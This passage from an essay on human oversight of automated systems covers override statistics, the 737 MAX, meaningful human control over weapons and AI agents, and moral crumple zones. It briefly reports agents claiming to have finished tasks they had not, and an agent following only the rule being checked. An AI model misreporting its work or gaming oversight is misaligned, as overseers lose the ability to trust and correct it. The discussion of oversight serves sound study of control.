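Telling the supervisor to be more cautious about overriding the machine helps less than one might expect. Her ability to tell errors from correct decisions, measured as d′ in signal detection theory, is about 2.3. If that stays the same and she overrides only one correct decision in 2,000, she spoils 50 decisions and catches 17 errors. She does slightly more good than harm only if she overrides so rarely that she catches about five errors and spoils about three correct decisions. These figures assume bell curves, which are least reliable at such extremes, but the result is close to Meehl's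 rule that she should intervene for a broken leg and otherwise leave the machine alone.

An employer who wants to use this calculation needs to know f, which is hard to measure. When an air traffic controller rejects the computer's plan and turns an aircraft, nobody sees what would have happened under the plan. Organizations usually investigate the accidents a supervisor failed to prevent, but seldom count the machine's good decisions that she reversed. That makes supervisors look more useful than they are. Assuming a figure for f, as the example does, can just as easily understate their usefulness.

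### What the calculation leaves out

A faulty update or a broken sensor may cause all 100 of the machine's errors in an hour, and thousands of copies of the same program may fail together. The calculation leaves this out because it treats the errors as scattered at random. A person who notices such a pattern can prevent most of the harm by stopping the system once. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches, so all five reports came from the same error.

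Error rates also change with conditions. Suppose a hospital's software misreads 0.1 per cent of scans, but 5 per cent after the hospital buys a new scanner. By the figures in the table, the radiologist who was adding 949 errors now prevents 1,550. If the hospital had withdrawn her authority to overrule the software while it was more accurate, it would have to notice the change, restore her authority and hope that she still had the skill to use it. A rule against overriding is safest where somebody keeps measuring the machine's accuracy and can suspend the rule quickly.

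An applicant who is refused a benefit can contest the decision only if someone has the power to reverse it. Errors are also likely to be more common among appealed decisions, because applicants know unusual facts about their own cases that the computer may have missed. Suppose 1,000 people appeal and the computer was wrong about 200 of them. An official no better than the supervisor in the example would correct 100 of the errors and spoil 8 of the 800 correct decisions. Accuracy can therefore be a reason to let a clerk overrule the computer on appeal, even if it is a reason not to let the same clerk do so on every file.

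Finally, someone has to decide what counts as an error. If a government instructs a system to reject every applicant from a district that votes for the opposition, then by the government's standard the system makes no errors when it rejects them all, and a clerk who approves one makes a mistake. A ruler who depends on thousands of clerks has to expect that some will refuse to comply. If the clerks cannot override the system, he needs only the few people who configure it. Clerks can also abuse their discretion by favouring friends or punishing people they dislike, and a fixed rule protects applicants from that. But a clerk's prejudice usually affects only the cases on her desk, while whoever controls the system can abuse it in every case at once.

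### Votes instead of vetoes

The supervisor in the calculation has a veto, but an organization can also combine human and machine judgement in other ways. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* that humans working with AI performed, on average, about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone, a real but not large loss. The average is based on 370 separate results, according to MIT Sloan, the researchers' business school.

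Two of the experiments they analysed show how widely results varied around the average. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent. People who had the AI's help were right 69 per cent of the time, four points lower than if they had always accepted its answer. In the other, people classified pictures of birds. They were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent.

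Vaccaro and colleagues found losses mainly when people had to make decisions, and better results when they created something, such as text or images. Only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, so that contrast is less certain. The survey is also dated, because its experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023 and most used systems far weaker than today's.

With stronger systems, the loss can be much greater. In 2025, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave about 1,300 members of the public descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong. Working alone, the AI models named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases, but people who used the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent. Some people left out symptoms that the model needed, and others did not take up a correct suggestion. Better models alone would not remove either problem.

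Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes another 2025 study, which supports the opposite view. It analyzed more than 40,000 diagnoses that people and AI models made for over 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than medical professionals or AI systems alone, because people and AI make systematically different errors that partly cancel out. Adding one AI model to a group of people improved its diagnoses, and so did adding people to a group of models.

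Nobody in these groups could overrule the others. The researchers combined the separate diagnoses by calculation, which gave each person something like a vote. A mistaken vote does less damage than a mistaken veto, and the person voting may still have information the machine lacks. The method suits cases where several experts can give an opinion before anyone has to act, so it would not help a pilot with ten seconds to decide. The diagnoses were also based on written cases, which are simpler than real patients. The Swedish breast-screening trial used a different arrangement, in which the software determined how many radiologists read each image but not whom to call back.

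### Airbus, Boeing and the 737 MAX

Aircraft makers have disagreed since the 1980s about whether pilots should be able to override flight computers. In the Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, the pilot moves a small stick and computers move the control surfaces. In normal operation, the computers prevent the aircraft from banking beyond 67 degrees or raising its nose far enough to stall, however hard the pilot pulls. Boeing's 777, introduced in 1995, also has computers between the pilot and the control surfaces. Its controls get heavier as the aircraft approaches a limit, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can exceed it.

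Airbus's hard limits help a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead. She can pull the stick all the way back at once, and the computers make the aircraft climb as steeply as it can without stalling. In an aircraft without such protection, she has to judge for herself how far she can pull before it stalls, which is difficult for a frightened person.

Boeing's soft limits allow for emergencies that no designer foresaw, in which damaging the aircraft may be better than hitting the ground. In 1985, a China Airlines 747 fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific. Its crew pulled out of the dive at about five times the force of gravity, far more than the design allowed. Parts of the tail broke off, but everyone on board survived. The case is not conclusive, because hard limits might have prevented the dive.

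Both makers' modern airliners have very few fatal accidents, and the aircraft differ in too many other ways for accident totals to show which approach is safer. Hard limits depend on correct data. In 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising level off Western Australia when a faulty unit sent its computers false readings of the angle at which the wings met the air. The computers twice pushed the nose down, injuring more than a hundred people, and the aircraft did not respond at first when the captain pulled back on his stick.

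The deadliest case of a computer counteracting its pilots involved Boeing aircraft, although Boeing was the maker that promised pilots final authority. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which tilted part of the tail to push the nose down when the aircraft seemed close to a stall. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and in both accidents that sensor gave a false reading and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. It had done nothing on almost every other flight, so its error rate averaged over all flights would have been very low.

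The pilots did have an override. They could raise the nose again with a switch on the control column, and two other switches cut the power to the motor that MCAS used. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals until the first crash. Pulling back on the column, which had stopped a runaway tail motor in earlier 737s, did not stop MCAS. The Lion Air captain countered it more than twenty times without finding out what was wrong. The day before, a different crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft. A third pilot happened to be in the cockpit, and the crew cut the power to the motor and landed safely.

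The Ethiopian crew cut the power to the motor that moved the tail, as Boeing had advised after the first crash. By then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail back with the hand wheel. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

These accidents are a strong counterexample to the view that a system which seldom fails may safely act against the pilot. They also count against the view that a formal right to override is enough. The pilots had that right, but the first crew did not know which system was working against them, and the second could not make the override work in time. Boeing's redesign addressed both problems. MCAS now compares two sensors, acts only once each time it detects a possible stall, and cannot push the nose down more than the pilot can counteract by pulling back on the controls.

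### Final authority whatever the accuracy

Charles Billings, a physician who studied aviation safety at NASA, argued in his 1990s work on human-centred automation that pilots must be in command of a flight because they bear the final responsibility for its safety. He rejected the idea that command should go to whichever of the two, pilot or machine, is more accurate. To command, he wrote, pilots have to take an active part, know what is happening and be able to monitor the automation, which must behave predictably. He also wanted the automation to monitor the pilots and have information about what they intend, and the pilots to know what the automation is set to do. Crews of the 737 MAX had almost none of these conditions.

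Billings's argument depends on the premise that the pilot is responsible for the flight. If a country held the manufacturer responsible for every automatic landing instead, the pilot's responsibility would no longer be a reason for her to command one. His list of conditions is still useful, because it explains what a pilot needs to be in command in practice.

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published as a draft in September 2026, applies a similar principle to AI models. Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) explains that the code would require Microsoft's own models never to resist correction or shutdown, which leaves no exception for a model that is right. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) adds that a model may not hide its actions from human auditors or continue past an agreed stopping point without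 new authorization. It must also fail at its task if succeeding would meaningfully violate the code. Microsoft would therefore accept some of the 999 wrongful overrides in order to be able to stop a model that has gone wrong.

The code gives some people more of this authority than others. According to Hennis, its own rules come first, then the policies of the organization that deploys the model, then the preferences of the user. A benefits clerk who worked with such a model would be a user, so where his judgement differed from his department's policy, the model would follow the department rather than him. The code is still a draft, which Microsoft has not yet used in training. The company plans for a revised version to guide the models it develops from 2027.

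The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, put the principle most broadly on 30 November 2026, when he said that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He warned of systems that could soon build their successors without human direction. He wants the G20 countries to agree on the principle in 2027, along with rules on disclosing risks, independent checks and beneficial use. The statement does not specify which humans should have control or over which decisions. A passenger, a pilot and a parliament could all claim it, and whose claim is strongest depends on why people should keep control.

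### Safety, legitimacy or dignity

One of Burnham's guardrails is that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in. The reason for it is safety, which is a good reason at present. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. Nobody can reliably estimate e for such a system, and an uncaught error might do vastly more harm than 20 wrongful shutdowns.

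But safety does not justify always letting humans overrule the machine. If a machine's record became good enough, and human overrides demonstrably made it worse, safety would be a reason to remove the override. Car makers already give drivers no override for airbags, and Airbus does not let pilots override its stall protection. On safety grounds, a court could also let only its best judges overrule an algorithm, and a company could replace human supervisors with a more reliable machine.

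Burnham also argues from legitimacy, saying that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (Koopman, 2026) reports that he had already said in September that governments, not technology companies, must take the biggest decisions about AI. This argument concerns who has the right to set a system's goals, so it holds however accurately the system pursues them.

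Legitimacy permits more automation than Burnham's slogan suggests. A parliament could require speed limiters that no driver can switch off, if it could later repeal the law. It could also let a computer decide tax refunds without a clerk, if taxpayers could appeal. But it could not hand over decisions in a way that later parliaments could not reverse, however well the machine performed. Microsoft's code meets the requirement of legitimacy only in part. Its models would accept human control, but a company decides which humans have priority, even if it consulted the public on the draft.

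Burnham's statement does not mention dignity, which many people probably have in mind when they object to a machine having the last word. A woman who loses custody of her child may want to explain herself to someone who can understand what the loss means and change the decision, even if a formula would make fewer mistakes on average. This supports a right to a human hearing in serious cases, but would still permit automatic decisions where the person affected prefers a quick answer, as most people do with a card payment.

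The supervisor's dignity is a weaker reason to give him the last word when other people bear the risk. A surgeon cannot ask her patients to accept more deaths so that she can keep control of her work, and a driver cannot ask this of pedestrians, though he could still drive on a private track. But a supervisor can fairly object to being made to pretend that he decides, as the benefits clerk is. If the department will not let the clerk overrule the computer in practice, it would treat him with more respect by sending the letters without his signature and giving him the appeals.

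## What meaningful human control requires beyond supervision

A clerk can sign every decision without controlling any of them. Campaigners against autonomous weapons were worried about such nominal control when they introduced the phrase "meaningful human control".

In March 2013, a British defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, promised that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". A month later, the campaign group Article 36 asked what this meant in *Killer Robots* (2013), which compares the promise with a 2011 Ministry of Defence paper. The ministry's paper describes an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a certain type of target and reports what it finds, so that a person can decide whether to attack. The ministry thought that letting the aircraft fire by itself would be "only a small technical step", and entirely legal if the system properly applied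 the laws of war. Somebody would still have chosen the area and the type of target. But somebody always sets some of a weapon's instructions, so a minister could claim that almost any weapon is under human control.

Article 36 asked for meaningful human control over each individual attack. Under this standard, the people responsible need information about the area, the reason the system suggested the target and the likely effects. An operator must start the attack through a positive action, and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) wrote that control must be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer".

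Article 36 also made a legal argument. The laws of war forbid attacks that would harm civilians excessively in relation to the military advantage, and no formula fixes what counts as excessive. A commander has to make a moral judgement, and the group held that the law has force because people who could break it choose to comply. This would count against relying on a machine's judgement even if the machine were accurate. The argument will be less persuasive to people who think the law exists mainly to protect civilians, because they would want to know whether the commander or the machine would kill fewer civilians.

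The phrase "meaningful human control" had become a central theme of United Nations talks by 2014, according to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), but states still have no agreed definition, and the United States has criticized it as subjective. Part of the trouble is that people dropped the words "over individual attacks" from the end of the phrase. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), points out that the control could then be over the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. A captain who decides when to switch on a ship's anti-missile gun controls the weapon in one sense, although nobody decides on each shot.

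The talks had produced no binding rules by the end of 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) records that a group of government experts adopted its report on 4 September. In November, states met in Geneva to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the talks take place. The Red Cross statement *Autonomous weapons* (ICRC, 2026) urged them to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Halfway through the meeting, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the number of states in favor of a binding agreement at 98. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the delegates instead gave themselves two years to suggest rules, which could be binding or optional. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result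 to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. According to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), Russia blocked formal negotiations, so the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028.

### Too fast for its critic

Article 36's requirements assume that the operator has time to use the information. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, had already doubted this in "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" (1960). He argued that even if people might eventually understand anything a machine does, they might understand it too late, so that their criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". Even a driver, for example, may hit a wall before he can react to seeing it. Wiener was answering people who thought that machines could never escape their makers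 because a machine does only what somebody designed it to do.

Wiener recalled the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he cannot make it stop. The apprentice watches the whole time and sees what is going wrong, so better monitoring would not have helped him. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. On this view, people have to exercise much of their control over a fast machine before it runs, so an account of control that covers only supervision is incomplete.

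### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the most influential account of this wider kind of control. It draws on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for ordinary actions. Their concept of guidance control requires a way of deciding that responds to reasons and that the person can regard as her own. A woman with a severe fear of open spaces lacks this control when she sees somebody in the street who needs help and knows she ought to go out, but cannot. Her own mind keeps her indoors, but it does not respond to what she recognizes as a good reason. The paper applies these two requirements to people and machines acting together.

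Their first condition is tracking. A system tracks a human reason if its behaviour would change when the reason changed. Suppose a commander wants to strike a building only if there are no children inside. A weapon tracks this reason if it would strike when no children were inside and hold back when there were. A weapon that cannot detect children may also strike a building with none inside, but only by luck. The weapon must also respond to changes in the commander's reasons. If she learns something that makes the strike wrong, the weapon must be able to abort it.

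A good record is therefore not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It sorted them correctly by detecting snow, which appeared in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. An overseer who checked only its answers on similar photographs would have found nothing wrong.

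The second condition is tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others can rightly hold her to account for those effects. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink when he knew he would drive.

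The same person has to understand both what the system can do and her own responsibility for it. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Between them, they have all the required understanding, but nobody is both able to prevent the harm and aware that she should. Naming a responsible general doesn't fix this by itself. Before using such a weapon, she would have to judge, among other things, whether it can comply with the law in that place, whether an enemy could tamper with its software and whether her staff could switch it off in time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can currently do all this.

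Later researchers asked how close to an action the reasons have to be. Baum and colleagues retell an example by Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio about a self-driving car. Proximal reasons are narrow and close to the action, such as the need to brake now or yield to this pedestrian. Distal reasons are more general and remote, such as the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. A car may respond perfectly to every proximal reason and still rush the whole way home, contrary to that plan. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a study of Tesla users, divides the scale more finely. Obeying the law is a moral reason, going home a strategic one, overtaking a tactical one and steering an operational one.

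The distinction between proximal and distal reasons helps explain how a person can be busy and still have little control. A driver who keeps correcting the steering supplies proximal reasons, but the distal reasons may come from a manufacturer who tuned the car to save time. Conversely, a passenger who never touches the wheel has some control over the trip if the car follows her plan.

### Watching without control, and control without watching

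Suppose the chemical plant puts a security guard beside the reactor's control panel at night. He has a stop button and an instruction to press it if anything looks wrong, but he does not know what a normal temperature is. The button would certainly stop the reactor, but he would not recognize a reason to press it, such as a clogged cooling pipe. He therefore adds almost nothing to tracking. He does not satisfy tracing either, even if he accepts that the company would blame him. The engineer who designed the automatic shutdown may satisfy tracing. If she does, the plant is under control because of her, and it would still be under control without the guard.

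A system can meet both conditions for meaningful human control without a supervisor. Suppose an airport train runs between two terminals on a closed track, with doors along the platforms, and nobody watches the individual trips. The train stops if a door opens or something blocks the line. Its engineers know how fast it can brake, have set its speed accordingly, and accept that they will have to answer for an accident. The train's behaviour tracks the reasons that matter on this route and traces back to people who understand it. Similarly, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest giving separate lanes to self-driving cars that cannot deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists, so that most of the difficult situations do not arise.

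Scholars disagree about whether this works for weapons. The philosopher Peter Asaro holds, as Article 36 did, that a human operator has to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. The lawyer Mark Roorda replied that a weapon may remain under control without this if commanders have followed a proper procedure, such as NATO's, for choosing targets and means. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control need not be close in time, but they do not share his confidence in present procedures. The airport train is an easy case because a fence, which someone has to check from time to time, keeps the surroundings as the engineers expected. On a battlefield, civilians move around, and the enemy has strong reasons to make conditions different from what the commander expected.

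Article 36 worried most about an officer who approves targets in seconds. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported such a case in *+972 Magazine* and Local Call. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that the army had used a program called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza for bombing, at one point as many as 37,000 people. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, dozens of times a day, and had contributed nothing except a stamp of approval. According to the officers, the main check was that the target was a man, although the army had found in a sample that the program was wrong about one time in ten. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

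The officers are anonymous and the army contradicts them, so outsiders cannot fully check their account. If it is accurate, an officer who approved 60 targets a day spent 20 minutes on them, and the program had wrongly marked about six. Checking for a man's name or voice would catch an error only when the program had picked a woman. Most of the people wrongly marked would have been men. Their innocence would not have changed his answer, so his approval did not track the reason that mattered most, even though he was in the loop.

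The officer comes closer to satisfying the tracing condition than the guard does, since he may have known the error rate and that others would hold him responsible. But he could not tell which six were wrong. The commanders could have changed the outcome, and on this account they knew the error rate and accepted it. If so, the bombing tracked their reasons quite well, and they controlled it. The officer's approval then mainly made it look as if somebody had considered each case.

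Having a supervisor is therefore not enough for meaningful human control, and some systems can be under such control without one. But when machines meet situations nobody foresaw, a supervisor who understands them and has time to act may be the only way to make the machines respond to new reasons.

### What an overseer needs

Tracking and tracing apply to a whole system and do not specify what an employer should give the person on duty. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start with that person in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They treat reducing risk as the aim of oversight and argue that an overseer is effective only if she meets four conditions.

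A human overseer needs causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button is a "pseudo-option", and so is a form that nobody reads. She also needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what her interventions would do. She needs self-control, the ability to decide on an action and carry it out. She lacks it if she is exhausted or if her job is so dull that no normal person could stay attentive, though a worker who hits the stop button by reflex as a robot swings towards a colleague still has it. Finally, she needs fitting intentions, because a racist who oversees a university's admissions software may have the other three and use them to reject the black applicants it ranks highly.

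| | Causal power | Epistemic access | Self-control | Fitting intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard with a stop button | Yes | No | Until he gets bored | Yes |
| Officer with 20 seconds a target | On paper | Very little | Doubtful | Hard to tell |
| Benefits clerk | Very little | Little | Yes | Under pressure |
| Ship's captain | Yes | Yes | Yes, if rested | Yes |

These conditions affect one another. An overseer with a few seconds to respond to a warning may not have time to understand it, and one with a split second may not have time to press the button. The clerk whose manager questions every departure from the computer's answer has a motive to stop looking for errors, which damages his intentions as well as his power. Sterz and colleagues also describe a hiring manager who must ensure that the software treats applicants fairly and must also invite only the best candidates. If the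 manager can correct an unfair ranking only by inviting people who look weaker, the two duties conflict. Some remedies take little effort, such as letting the overseer form a view of a case before she sees the machine's answer.

According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a responsible one who also means well. People seem to sense part of this. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which a drone crashed while participants were overseeing it. Those who had no meaningful choice felt that they knew less and had less to do with the crash. An overseer who feels that nothing depends on her may also try less hard, though such feelings do not determine who is responsible.

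The two accounts treat bad intentions differently. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers and uses it anyway to win an advantage. They conclude that the weapon is under meaningful human control, because it responds to her reasons and she knows what it will do. Sterz and colleagues would call her an ineffective overseer, since she has no intention of reducing the risk. Both descriptions can be true. A court can use the first to decide whom to question, and an army can use the second to avoid appointing commanders like her.

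### Whose reasons, and who could check

The commander's case brings out an objection to tracking, which is that it leaves open whether the operator's, the designer's or the legislature's reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car should track the rules of the road and some of the unwritten conventions among road users, but probably not one driver's private interpretation of them. The car would then not speed for a passenger who is late for a flight, and most people would approve. But whose reasons should count is an ethical or political question, and engineers cannot derive the answer from the definition, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge.

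In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) tried to clear up an ambiguity about which kind of reasons a system must track. As Baum and colleagues report his view, it must track normative reasons, which really count in favour of an action, and not just whatever motivates somebody. This would exclude the commander's wish to win at any cost. Veluwenkamp sees that it also raises a new difficulty. If a good reason is a reason for everybody, a system that responds to it is not responding to anyone in particular, so tracking no longer helps to identify who is in control. An ambulance drone that always flew to the most urgent patient would respond to good reasons, but those reasons would not belong to its operator any more than to anyone else.

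Baum and colleagues reply that many reasons belong to people through their roles. A supervisor, for example, has a reason to make time for her students that a stranger lacks. This reply works well where an identifiable person holds a recognized role, and they accept that it limits the account to such cases. It would be harder to apply to a system that a hundred companies and agencies run together.

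Measuring tracking is a separate problem, because tracking depends on what the system would have done in different circumstances. *Meaningful human control* (2021), a paper about designing AI systems, observed that nobody had yet specified general properties that engineers could build in to achieve tracking and tracing. Researchers have since tried to test tracking in driving. *CARE-Drive* (2026) presents a method for testing whether AI models that drive by interpreting images and text change their decisions systematically when the tester states a relevant human reason. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes a simulator study in which people overtake in a car that manages its own speed and part of the steering. The researchers compare the drivers' behaviour with how much control they said they felt.

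Both methods make the idea more testable, but each can mislead. A model may change its decision because a certain word appears in its instructions, much as the wolf program responded to snow. Drivers may feel in control of a car that would have done the same without them. A tester can also try only some of the situations in which a reason might change, and has to decide how many correct responses are enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask for a "reasonable threshold" without setting one. The airport train faces few enough situations that a tester can try most of them, but a car in a city or an AI agent with access to somebody's email faces too many.

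A last objection is that the account makes control too easy to claim. Tracing requires only one person who understands the system and accepts that she may have to answer for it, and she can be far from the machine. A company could name a senior engineer, produce a policy that its software follows and announce that the software is under meaningful human control. The account offers some protection against this, because the system must respond to reasons "demonstrably and verifiably" and the engineer must actually understand it. The two conditions are also only necessary, so a system that meets them might still fail some further requirement. But this protection depends on someone outside the company being able to check whether the conditions are met.

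Even an honest claim of meaningful human control may be of little comfort to the supervisor. Suppose the head of a benefits department understands the computer, has set its rules to match the law and answers for it to parliament. The system is then arguably under meaningful human control. But the clerk who signs the letters still does the work that has not been automated, defers to the computer and serves ends that someone else chose. Meaningful human control puts a machine under the control of some people, and the person supervising it need not be one of them. A claim that humans are in control is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which humans and what they control.

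### Setting rules beforehand and inspecting afterwards

People can do little to monitor AI agents while the agents are working, so Baum and colleagues proposed in September 2026 to move much of the oversight to before and after the work. They call this anticipatory oversight and see it as a way to make an agent track distal reasons.

Their example is the head of a research group who uses an AI agent to manage her correspondence. It sorts her messages, drafts routine replies, and arranges and declines meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. If she checked each item, she might as well do the work herself, but if she only glanced at totals, she would miss what matters to her.

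Instead, she writes what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda. In it, she states the agent's purposes, such as keeping her calendar workable, and which takes priority when they conflict. She sets boundaries on what the agent may do and which information it may use, and lists considerations, such as her duty to her students, for cases that the rules do not settle. She also specifies when the agent must stop and ask her, for example when it is uncertain or the stakes are high. She can therefore still intervene while the agent is working, but she decides in advance what should prompt her to do so. Later she inspects what the agent did, revises the agenda and starts again.

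Suppose the agent declines a series of meetings, each for a sensible reason: the slot was taken or the request came late. Over a week, most of the people it turns away are students, who tend to ask at short notice, while journalists and collaborators booked long before. The head would never have chosen this, but she could not see it from any single refusal. Or suppose the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to a colleague who has a fair reason to see it, then does the same for several others, until confidential work is circulating widely. By inspecting the pattern, she may discover a commitment she had never thought to write down.

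This improves on approving items one at a time, because a person reviewing each refusal would probably have approved them all. It also heeds Wiener's warning that the purpose has to be right before a fast machine starts. And it gives the supervisor the planning and teaching that make the job worth having.

Inspecting the agent's decisions is hard because there are so many of them. An agent that handles 40 items an hour gets through 1,600 in a 40-hour week, and reading each for 30 seconds would take more than 13 hours. The supervisor has to rely on summaries, which include only what somebody thought to count. Suppose the agent declined 20 of 30 meeting requests from students and 15 of 60 from other people. She would see at once that it refused students more often if the software grouped requests by type of sender, but not if it listed the 35 refusals by date. Baum and colleagues therefore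 require a record that a person can read and compare with the agenda. A million justifications that nobody can read would not meet this requirement.

Baum and colleagues also require that the agenda can express reasons and exceptions instead of a flat list of rules, and that revising it reliably changes what the agent does. Present agents may not meet these demands. Baum and colleagues cite a test by Natalie Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported finishing tasks that the system's state showed were unfinished. An inspector who relied on those reports would have missed the discrepancy. Baum and colleagues conclude that if nobody can meet the requirements for a high-risk use, organizations should put off using the agent.

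Inspection also comes too late to fix some mistakes. The head can apologize to a student and offer another meeting, but she cannot take back a manuscript that a rival has read. The proposal suits work whose errors are small, frequent and reversible, because each round then improves the next with little harm done. For other work, the agenda has to require the agent to ask before acting. She must therefore foresee which actions cannot be undone, and the agent must recognize them before taking them.

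Baum and colleagues consider the objection that a written agenda, a log and a schedule of reviews may create an illusion of control, since they look like oversight whether or not anybody uses them. A company could fill in the documents for the regulator and let the agent carry on as before. Baum and colleagues answer that a serious agenda differs visibly from a compliance form, that a real inspection involves looking at patterns over time, and that the person in charge has to answer for harm even if the paperwork was perfect. They admit that these features make an illusion easier to recognize but do not prevent it.

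Their definition of tracking suggests a more direct test. The head could add a rule that students come before journalists and see whether the refusals change the following week. If nothing changes after several revisions, she does not control the agent, however complete her records are. By this test, the tutors who commented on an AI learning assistant had very little control, since their comments changed it only once. The test is hard to pass with paperwork alone, but it is not conclusive, because an agent can follow the rule that somebody is checking and neglect the others.

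The example also makes the supervisor's position look stronger than it may be elsewhere, since the head of a research group sets most of her own goals. Baum and colleagues note that an employer, a funder or a regulator may dictate part of what a person can write into the agenda. An office worker might receive an agent whose agenda the company has already written and whose records a manager inspects. The worker would then oversee only the cases that the agent hands back because it cannot settle them.

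## Responsibility and law when the supervisor has little real control

Jacques Ellul described, with dismay, a future in which people would have no responsibility in technical operations because they would have nothing left to decide. A supervisor can also have almost nothing to decide and still bear all the responsibility when something goes wrong. For example, an office worker who sees only the cases that an AI agent hands back may still have to answer for the thousands it settled alone.

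### The moral crumple zone

Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) named this position after the part of a car that crushes in a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had only limited control over an automated system bears the brunt of the blame, which protects the system and the reputation of the people who built and run it. Elish thinks this can happen by accident or by intention.

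In March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stuck open, and cooling water drained away. The operators had to infer the water level from an indirect reading, which misled them into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures", and newspapers put human error in their headlines. The newspapers gave less attention to the control room's designers, or to the managers, who had left a troublesome pipe in service for weeks to avoid shutting down the reactor.

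Elish contrasts this with a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the mid-1980s, the Therac-25, a computerized radiation machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the public heard of it, and the technicians had no way to see that the machine had malfunctioned. Operators therefore seem most likely to become moral crumple zones when an accident makes news at once and they could have done something about it, however little. If designers give a powerless supervisor a stop button, they may mainly be giving other people a reason to blame him.

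Elish writes about public perception rather than legal liability. She chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they cannot show how often operators take blame that belongs to others. She expected new cases involving self-driving cars, and prosecutors were already considering one when she wrote.

### The test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In the driver's seat was Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. The contributing causes it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment,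 weak supervision of its operators and failure to address automation complacency, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's lax oversight of such tests.

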